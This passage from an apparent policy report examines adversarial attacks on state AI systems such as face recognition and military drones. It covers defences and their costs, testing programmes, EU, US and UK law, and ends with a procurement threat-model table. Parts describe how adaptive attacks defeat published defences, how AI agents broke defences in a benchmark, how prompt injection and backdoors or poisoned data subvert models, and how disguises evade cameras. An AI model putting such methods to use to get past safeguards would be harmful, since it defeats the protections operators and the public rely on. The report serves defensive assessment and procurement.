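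Cities have little data to answer these questions for their own streets. In February 2026, San Francisco still didn't know where the 1,593 stoppages had happened or how long each had lasted, because Waymo had claimed that the details were confidential, so the city's emergency planners couldn't check whether the cars tended to stop near fire stations, hospitals or evacuation routes. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. This rule would have prevented the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but it doesn't help the city predict how many cars might block its streets next time.

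## What technical defences achieve and what they cost

Some defences, such as liveness checks for face recognition, protected meters for power grids and sensor cross-checks for vehicles, suit only one kind of system, while others apply to almost any machine-learning system. Most defences that work on the model itself take one of three approaches, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025): training the model to read altered inputs correctly, using a second model to detect and reject them, or cleaning each input before the model processes it. Defences around the model, such as digital signatures and limits on queries, usually reduce accuracy less and stop different attacks.

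### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while it learns and train it on the results. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed this as a search inside another search:

*θ*\* = arg min average[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)], with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each training picture *x* with correct label *y*, the inner search looks for the change *δ* within the limit *ε* that makes the loss *L* as high as possible. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on these altered pictures. If the inner search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computing.

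RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting models. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other tests use CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds and larger pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

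| Test | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy of the leading model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68 percent | 73.71 percent |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22 percent | 42.66 percent |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80 percent | 62.12 percent |

An undefended model on the CIFAR-10 list gets 94.78 percent of ordinary pictures right and none of the attacked ones. Madry's model got 44 percent of attacked pictures right. The method has improved a lot since then, but the top model on the list still gets about one attacked picture in four wrong.

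Robust models are generally less accurate than undefended ones on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four tests. About half of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, and exact matches alone gave a range of 4 to 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is only 1.1 points behind the undefended model used for comparison, but it is a much larger network and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. It makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5 percent of CIFAR-10 right.

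Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better methods may exist. More data and computing help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training on far more images. A police force that buys a finished product can't do this training itself and would need a supplier willing to pay for it.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard with several kinds of change and found failures that the standard test misses. A few of those failures are unsurprising, because some of the changes were nearly ten times the size the models had trained for. But a fugitive can also exceed that size, as Gilmer and colleagues did when they drew a line across a handwritten digit.

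### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If *p*A is a cautious estimate of how often the model gives that answer, and *p*B a cautious estimate for the runner-up, the certified radius is

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

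where *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

This means that no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the system's answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes. The guarantee holds even for attack methods that nobody has invented yet, which no test can establish.

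But a radius of 0.64 is small. A face picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A mask that covered half the picture and changed each value there by 0.3 would produce a total change of about 41, or 64 times the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover the mask. It also does not cover a stolen password, which lets an intruder in without changing any input, or a planted news story, which the model may read correctly.

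A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model which gave the same answer to everything would receive a certificate for every input. An altered picture can receive one too, if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong category. The certificate then guarantees that small changes won't correct the mistake. Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence research agency, also warn that attackers can use certificates to work out where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

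The system also has to run the model once on each noisy copy of the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands. With *σ* = 0.5 and 99.9 percent confidence, if the model gives every copy the same label, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the certified radius only from about 1.23 to about 1.91. A street camera that processed ten faces a second, with 10,000 copies of each, would need 100,000 model runs a second.

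*LipNeXt* (2026), which promotes a rival method, argues that smoothing's false certificates, which typically affect fewer than one input in 1,000, are unacceptable for security. That seems too strict, because the models make ordinary mistakes far more often. Smoothing's modest benefits are a better reason to doubt it. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), it lowered the success rate of attacks on software that detects network intruders by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another.

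### Why defences fail when attackers adapt

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis has defeated. Many of these defences made the attacker's search for errors fail without removing the errors. Calculated attacks search by following the model's gradient. If a defence rounds off the input or adds a random step, the gradient disappears or points the wrong way, and the standard attack fails. An attacker who knows about the defence can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the search, and often then finds the same errors.

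In an adaptive evaluation, testers know how the defence works and design an attack for it. Such tests can greatly lower a defence's measured robustness. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now have a robust accuracy below 2 percent. A recent entry fell from 75.28 to 73.10 percent when testers used a stronger attack, and another fell from 71.28 to 64.20. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured one ImageNet model's robust accuracy at 48.4 percent under one standard attack and 42.4 percent under a standard set of attacks. A test result is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack may always exist.

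Inventors of defences are also poor judges of their own work. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that the thirteen defences one team got around had all already undergone adaptive evaluation. Their inventors had tried to break them but hadn't found the right attack.

AI agents can now do some of the work of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether agents given the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences could produce images that got past each one. In the paper's final version, the agents together broke 37 percent of the 51 and 87 percent of a simpler set that Google wrote for students. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the 51, compared with 13 percent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would probably do better. A defender can use the same agents to test a product before buying it, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

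The same pattern has appeared in language models, which some agencies may use to read news or reports. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text, hoping the model will follow them. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences and broke them all. Defences have improved since. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. An intelligence service could make many more attempts, though, and the same post calls complete prevention impossible in general.

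### Detecting and cleaning inputs

A detector that rejects altered inputs leaves the main model unchanged, but it makes the system less accurate when it rejects ordinary inputs by mistake. Researchers often leave out these false alarms, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found in most evaluations of agent security. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks but flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour, which would make it unusable. Even a detector that flagged 1 percent of ordinary inputs would stop 1,000 of 100,000 people at a station.

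Cleaning an input means blurring, compressing or redrawing it to remove the attacker's pattern. This also removes fine detail, which matters when a face is only a few dozen pixels wide. An adaptive attacker treats the cleaning step *g* as part of the model *f* and looks for a change *δ* to the input *x* that survives cleaning, so that the output *f*(*g*(*x* + *δ*)) is still wrong.

### Signed data and known origins

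A signature is a more limited but much more reliable check. If a camera contains a secret key and signs each frame as it records it, the recognition software can reject any frame that someone has changed or replaced on the way. This would stop an injection attack like Jake Moore's at Waterloo station if the intruder altered the video after the camera signed it. Each frame also needs a time or a serial number, or an intruder could replay last week's genuine video.

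Signing camera footage doesn't protect against a mask, because the camera accurately records what is in front of it. Signing also fails if all the cameras share one key, as the Unitree robots did. An agency therefore has to give each camera its own key, replace stolen keys and keep the system running when a certificate expires. Old cameras often can't sign footage at all.

Signatures can also protect training data. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, propose signing each example and its label together when someone labels it. Bob could then no longer add his photographs to Alice's folder unnoticed, because they would lack a valid signature. An attacker would have to alter the data before labelling or get a job as a labeller, and having several people label each example would make the second route harder. If the agency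 later finds poisoned data, it can return to an earlier, trusted version.

Data provenance records show where an item came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was true. A planted news story is still false even if its website and date of collection are recorded perfectly, though the record helps an analyst find everything else from the same website. Similarly, the signature on police data may belong to the officer who recorded a burglary as lost property.

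### Checking a supplier's model for backdoors

A signature on a model file shows that the buyer has the file the supplier released, but the supplier or one of its contractors may have planted a backdoor before signing. Researchers have built scanners that look for backdoors. For each answer the model can give, the scanner searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer when added to almost any input. If the pattern for one answer is far smaller than the others, the model may contain a backdoor.

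Scanning for backdoors works best when the trigger signal is a small patch and the model chooses from a short list of answers. A face recognition model outputs an embedding instead, so the scanner has much more to search. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can also choose a signal it doesn't search for, such as an unusual combination of ordinary objects. A suspicious result is still useful, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. There are also theoretical backdoors that no inspection could reveal.

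A buyer can run a second model from an unrelated supplier on some of the same inputs and examine cases where the two disagree. If someone uses a backdoor planted in one model, it should show up as a disagreement. The buyer has to pay for a second licence and have someone review the disagreements, and the method fails if both suppliers started from the same public model.

### Fewer queries and second sources

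Raff and colleagues recommend making it harder for attackers to practise on the model. An operator can require identification before answering, return "match" or "no match" instead of a score, and retrain regularly so that an attack stops working before the attacker can use it much. They cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with perfect knowledge. A one in three chance would deter many fugitives but not an army attacking hundreds of drones. An opponent who can buy the same product can also practise on that copy without the operator's restrictions.

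An independent second source protects against more kinds of attack. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the check and obtained $77 million. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have made the fraud much harder without any change to the face recognition model. This would be inconvenient, especially for people who live far from an office or lose their key. The second source also has to be separate from the first, unlike a photo line-up that police build around a face match.

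### The case against robust models

Raff and two colleagues argue from examples like this that most organisations don't need robust models. They worked at the security company CrowdStrike, Syracuse University and the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. They sorted attacks by type and by the attacker's knowledge of the model. They judged evasion realistic only when the attacker has partial or little knowledge, reasoning that somebody with full knowledge has usually broken into the organisation already and has easier ways to do harm. They consider poisoning too unlikely to justify a robust model, and think other tools can handle most theft of information.

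The researchers meant these judgements for companies, where they are reasonable, but several fail for states. In their case studies, robust models were most useful after data had been stolen, or when customers held the product and could take it apart, as with antivirus software. An army that regularly loses drones to the enemy is in the same position, because the enemy can take them apart. Poisoning also isn't unlikely when a forecasting model uses data from the open web. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents may also make it worthwhile to attack systems that human hackers used to ignore.

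Raff and colleagues call adversarial attacks a special risk for governments, whose opponents can try many methods at once. They recommend that governments and their suppliers assess their models and harden those at highest risk, which leaves open the question of which models those are.

### When a robust model starts to pay

Their cost model helps to answer it. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and training is free, the robust model pays once

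*p* > *z*/*A*

In one example, the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, so a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models lost an average of about 8.5 points of accuracy from roughly 83 percent, so attacks would have to make up about 10 percent of all inputs before a robust model was worth using.

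Two changes make the calculation fit state uses better. A successful attack may cost *k* times as much as an ordinary error, and the robust model may get only a share *q* of attacked inputs right. The robust model then pays once

*p* > *z*/(*z* + *kq*)

The illustrative figures below show what share of inputs must be attacks before it is worthwhile to make the model robust, if doing so lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs from 95 to 90 percent.

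| Cost of a successful attack | Robust model gets 90 percent of attacks right | 60 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 5.3 percent | 7.7 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 times as much | 0.55 percent | 0.83 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 100 times as much | 0.06 percent | 0.08 percent | 0.5 percent |

At a station with 100,000 passers-by, the middle figure in the last row corresponds to about 83 people wearing calculated patterns. No police force has reported anything like that. People who evade cameras mostly use hats and masks, against which *q* may be close to zero, in which case the robust model is never worth using. By contrast, if an enemy put patterns on half the vehicles a drone had to recognise, the robust model would be worth using even if all errors counted equally, as long as it got more than 5 percent of the attacked inputs right.

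High stakes alone aren't enough reason to choose the robust model, because ordinary errors can also lead to someone's imprisonment or death. The five points of lost accuracy mean more errors when nobody is attacking the system, including face searches that wrongly identify innocent people. If an accidental false match does as much harm as one caused by an attacker, *k* is close to 1 and the robust model is hard to justify.

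An agency can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of inputs by hand, which Raff and colleagues recommend in any case. If 300 inputs show no attack, *p* is probably below 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.08 percent, the agency would have to check about 3,700. Both estimates depend on staff being able to recognise an attack, and they apply only to the period sampled. If the attacker is a patient government, *p* may be zero for years and then very high on one night. An army might therefore use its more accurate model in peacetime and keep a robust one ready, but it would have to switch before the first attack, and the enemy chooses when that happens.

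## Testing, procurement and law

The choice between an accurate model and a robust one depends on how often each fails under attack. Few police forces or ministries can measure that themselves, so they rely on tests by researchers, government laboratories and suppliers. Rules written specifically for AI mostly cover accuracy, bias and rights. Attacks usually fall under general computer-security law, which was designed for hacked networks and barely covers masks or planted news stories.

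### Who takes part in physical tests

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses meant to hide the wearer from software. Six of the papers tested 25 people in total, and two of those six tested only one person each. The number of subjects in the seventh was unknown. Only one paper reported its subjects' race, and none discussed consent. Many subjects were the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues.

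Such small samples are weak evidence even when every trial succeeds. At 95 percent confidence, a pattern that works on everyone who tries it could still work for as few as 5 percent of people if one person tried it, 55 percent if five did and 74 percent if ten did. Those figures also assume that the people were chosen at random, and friends are not a random sample. A shirt hangs differently on a heavier or shorter wearer, and some attacks might depend on skin colour. Activists had asked several of the reviewers about using these methods in dangerous situations, where a failure could mean arrest.

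Academic practice seems to have improved only a little, judging by the 2026 studies of disguises and printed T-shirts described earlier, which used 14 and eight people. Government laboratories recruit far more people. Biometric Update reported that an earlier test of liveness checks by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used 661 volunteers, chosen to represent a range of demographics. A later test of selfie matching used 1,632, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But these volunteers played honest customers who wanted the software to recognise them, and large samples of people trying to avoid recognition are much rarer.

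### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on attacks against AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists four results that anyone can use: Armory, a platform for repeatable tests; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a set of attacks and defences; APRICOT, a dataset for testing printed patches; and a collection of practice defences from Google. The Google collection appears to be the student set in which AI agents later broke most of the defences.

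DARPA also gave some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported, and planned to wind the project down in fiscal 2024. A DARPA official called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", but the testing tools will probably stay useful longer than the defences because a buyer can add new attacks to them.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. It will test ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors,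 so fooling one camera may not be enough. The amount of information it receives about the system will vary between tests, which should show how much an enemy gains by capturing a vehicle. Both teams that specialise in hacking and teams that make physical decoys could apply.

This is much closer to a real threat model than the rules of the laboratory game that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The programme exists because the military lacks such tests. DARPA's *SABER* states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's public descriptions cover the programme's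 aims and methods but give no test results. The most useful results may stay classified, because a list of attacks that work on a vehicle would also help the enemy.

### The DHS identity tests

DHS tests remote identity checks, in which someone uses a phone to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tests three parts of this process separately. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* gives the first-round results.

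| Part | Genuine users accepted by the median system | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the selfie to the document | 99 percent | 99.99 percent of impostors |
| Liveness check | 96 percent | 53 percent of presentations using the most successful false face |
| Document check | 79 percent | 87 percent of fake documents |

About one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole process. Multiplying the three acceptance rates gives almost exactly that result. Without the document check, only about one in 20 would have failed.

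A fraudster doesn't have to beat all three parts. Someone whose fake document shows his own photograph passes the selfie match and the liveness check as himself, so only the document check can stop him. The median system would miss about 13 percent of such fakes. Someone with a stolen genuine document has to imitate its owner, and the median liveness check misses 47 percent of attempts that use the most successful attack. So a government that bought the software for its excellent face matching would have strengthened the part these two attackers avoid.

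Individual products varied widely. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven document checkers accepted more fakes than DHS's limit allowed. One rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 liveness checks that ask nothing of the user met the limit for missed attacks. That check, made by Paravision, missed 1.7 percent of attacks. One of six checks that require the user to act missed no attacks but narrowly exceeded the limit for rejecting genuine users.

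Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS announced a second round in September 2026, which also covers deepfakes and AI-generated documents. Testing will continue into 2027. Each company that enters a deepfake detector must contribute 1,000 images that its own product detects but others may not. This gives DHS a varied collection cheaply, but leaves out deepfakes that none of the companies can detect, which are the ones a capable attacker would choose. Recognising false images is also only part of the defence against an injection attack. The software should detect that a picture did not come from the phone's camera, even if it looks perfect.

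DHS keeps its test images secret, which is sensible because companies could otherwise tune their products to them. It also hides the companies' names by default, which is harder to justify. Companies that did well have identified themselves, but a buyer can't tell whether a silent supplier did badly or never took part. DHS plans to publish names by default from the third round. Until then, a buyer can require bidders to disclose their results.

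### The EU's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a threat model. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Suppliers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. To decide which measures are appropriate, a supplier has to consider who might attack, but the Act doesn't specify which attackers to consider or set a minimum test score.

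Article 15's phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes a hacker better than an officer who uses his own login to track a former girlfriend. Other articles require systems to keep logs and the agencies using those systems to provide human oversight, which may help to catch him. But a supplier could comply with Article 15 and still give little thought to misuse by insiders.

Suppliers assess many high-risk systems themselves. A supplier of police biometrics can also do this if it fully applies the EU's harmonised technical standards. Otherwise, a public regulator must assess the product. The content of the standards therefore matters, because if they require only a test with printed photographs, few suppliers will pay for further testing.

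High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include police face recognition and safety components of power grids. Cars and drones come mainly under transport law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force can't avoid the Act just by calling an ordinary investigation a security matter, but an intelligence service that buys the same face recognition software for its own work has no duty under Article 15.

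None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as police biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A city buying cameras now should write its security requirements into the contract instead of waiting for the law.

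The limits on live face recognition have applied since February 2025. Police may use it in public places only to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. London's general watchlist would be hard to fit within these limits. A person wanted only for missing a court date, like those the Met's cameras found near the May 2026 march, would probably not qualify unless the underlying offence was one of the listed crimes.

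### US requirements

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is unusually direct in requiring realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Those would include decoys, jamming and adversarial patterns. But the requirement depends on the department's ability to run such tests. According to DARPA, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages its SABER programme, said that no well-developed capability exists to assess deployed battlefield AI for vulnerability to such countermeasures. The directive also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to facial recognition at the gate of a base.

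In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to write a security policy for all its AI systems and a security framework for the companies that supply them. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. These are the right risks to cover, and the requirement covers insiders more fully than Article 15 does.

Civilian federal agencies follow a White House memo of April 2025, M-25-21, under which uses such as identifying people by their faces for law enforcement are presumed to be "high-impact". Agencies must test these uses beforehand, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train staff, and they had until April 2026 to comply. The assessment covers the purpose, the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public and an independent review, but it has no section on attackers. Federal computer-security law separately requires agencies to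 assess threats to their systems. An agency can therefore assess both fairness and hacking without considering whether someone could fool the system by wearing a silicone mask.

Under a companion memo on procurement, agencies should obtain the right to monitor and evaluate what they buy. Neither memo applies to state or local police, so the sheriff's office in Jacksonville must follow only state law, local rules and the terms of its contract.

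### Police facial recognition in Britain

No law specifically governs police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. Police rely on their general powers, a government code for surveillance cameras and professional guidance, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls this "a vast patchwork system".

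The High Court's April 2026 ruling for the Met concerned the force's policy for overt use of live facial recognition, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026) explains that the claimants argued the policy left officers too much discretion, not that the technology was unlawful in itself. The judges found the policy clear and foreseeable enough, a standard that a force can meet without testing whether anyone can alter its watchlist. The claimants brought no separate challenge under the law that makes public bodies consider equality, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, and they said they would appeal. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow case left significant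 questions unanswered.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a facial recognition law, a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. Police could use it only where they believe wanted people might be present, and independent testers would have to check it for bias by age, gender and race. The announcement doesn't mention tests against disguises, false video or misuse by staff. The code of practice could add these at little extra cost, since the volunteers from the bias tests could walk past the cameras again wearing disguises such as hats.

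How much the watchdog can enforce depends on details that ministers haven't settled. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked who will judge whether each technology works and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached" and wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist. Scotland intends to settle whether police use is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). Settling the law first also helps security, because a force can demand more from a supplier before it has bought and installed the cameras.

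### What secrecy hides

Keeping alert thresholds, network diagrams and test images secret helps protect a system from attackers, but some secrecy mainly protects the operator from criticism. DHS didn't release detailed results from an earlier test of document checks with 12 participants, and said only that the results had given companies clear targets for improvement. An agency that bought one of the tested products had no public warning that it might perform badly.

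Public registers have similar gaps. The EU's Act places police and border systems in a part of its database that the public can't see. US agencies publish inventories of their AI but leave out national security systems. DHS's 2025 inventory did list Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to search faces, and classified it as high-impact. It also showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already using the app but had not finished its impact assessment. The agency still had a few months to comply, but without the inventory outsiders might never have known the assessment was unfinished. They still can't tell from an inventory entry how well the app resists attack.

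In Britain, missing records are often the obstacle. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A watchdog could require police forces to keep such records and to report suspected attacks confidentially, so that it could warn other forces without alerting the attacker.

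### Legal risk for people who test without permission

Outside researchers found many of the weaknesses in this field, and some risk prosecution or a lawsuit for doing so. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar et al., 2018) examines how American law might treat attacks on models. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers replacing a model while someone downloads it, but it covers poisoning and adversarial examples only if a court accepts that altered data is "code" that damages a computer. On that reading, putting a sticker on a stop sign might count as transmitting code to a car.

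At the time, some courts also treated a breach of a website's terms of service as unauthorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren was a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Court ruled that he hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for searching it didn't matter under the statute. A researcher who only breaks a service's terms is therefore much safer than in 2018. But the ruling also makes it harder for federal prosecutors to use this statute against officers who misuse plate readers, so they have to rely on other laws, such as those against stalking.

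In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy protects researchers less than a change in the law would, because it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. US copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a new one for studying bias in generative AI. Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for good-faith researchers.

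Kumar and colleagues also thought that copyright would rarely protect a model from extraction, since a rebuilt model doesn't copy the original's code. They thought trade secret law might protect it if the owner had taken reasonable precautions. A supplier may therefore have weak legal protection against a competitor that extracts its model, but a researcher who reports a flaw still has reason to fear being sued by the supplier.

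A police force can remove most of the legal uncertainty about testing its own system by giving named testers written permission and requiring the supplier to agree not to sue them. Jake Moore's test at Waterloo could have been a crime if the operators had not cooperated.

### An extract from a procurement threat model

A city police force buying cameras that search for people on a watchlist could include the extract below in its contract. The extract covers ordinary errors as well as attacks, because a wrongful stop does the person the same harm either way.

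| Actor | Access | Likely method | Consequence | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted person | Own face, clothes and route | Hat, scarf or another street | Police miss him and never know | 200 volunteers pass with and without simple disguises | Operational commander |
| Officer or operator | Login, watchlist and threshold | Adds an acquaintance or deletes a suspect | Stalking, or a missed arrest | An authorised tester makes 60 improper changes without warning the log reviewers | Head of professional standards |
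| Supplier, or someone who hacks it | Updates and remote repairs | Installs an altered model or copies data | Every camera fails or leaks | The system must reject an unsigned update, and every new version must pass a fixed set of pictures | Head of technology |
| Foreign service or criminal group | A roadside camera or stolen password | Copies video and the watchlist, or replaces the feed | Exposed informants, or misses that nobody notices | Authorised hackers start from one camera and try to reach the server and replay old video | Head of information security |
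| No attacker | A passer-by resembles someone on the list | Ordinary false match | Police stop an innocent person | Testers measure false alerts by group, and supervisors review how officers check identity | Operational commander |

The force has to set a pass mark for each test before it sees the results. If the log reviewers catch all 60 improper changes, the force can be about 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. With 200 different volunteers, it can estimate the share of disguised people the system misses to within about seven percentage points. Testing 20 volunteers ten times each would cost less but would show much less about how the system performs on different faces.

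Kumar and colleagues suggest ranking attacks by damage, reliability, ease, the number of people affected and how easily an attacker could discover the method. The force can use these criteria to decide which test to pay for first, but it shouldn't simply add the scores. Stealing a watchlist could get people killed, yet it might score lower in total than wearing a hat that fools facial recognition, because the theft takes more effort.

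Lawful protesters who cover their faces don't appear in the table. If the force listed them as attackers, the supplier would have a contractual reason to defeat their masks. Each owner should sign their row and repeat its test whenever the software, threshold or watchlist policy changes. The contract should also let an outside auditor see the failed tests, since the owners have an interest in reporting only those the system passed.
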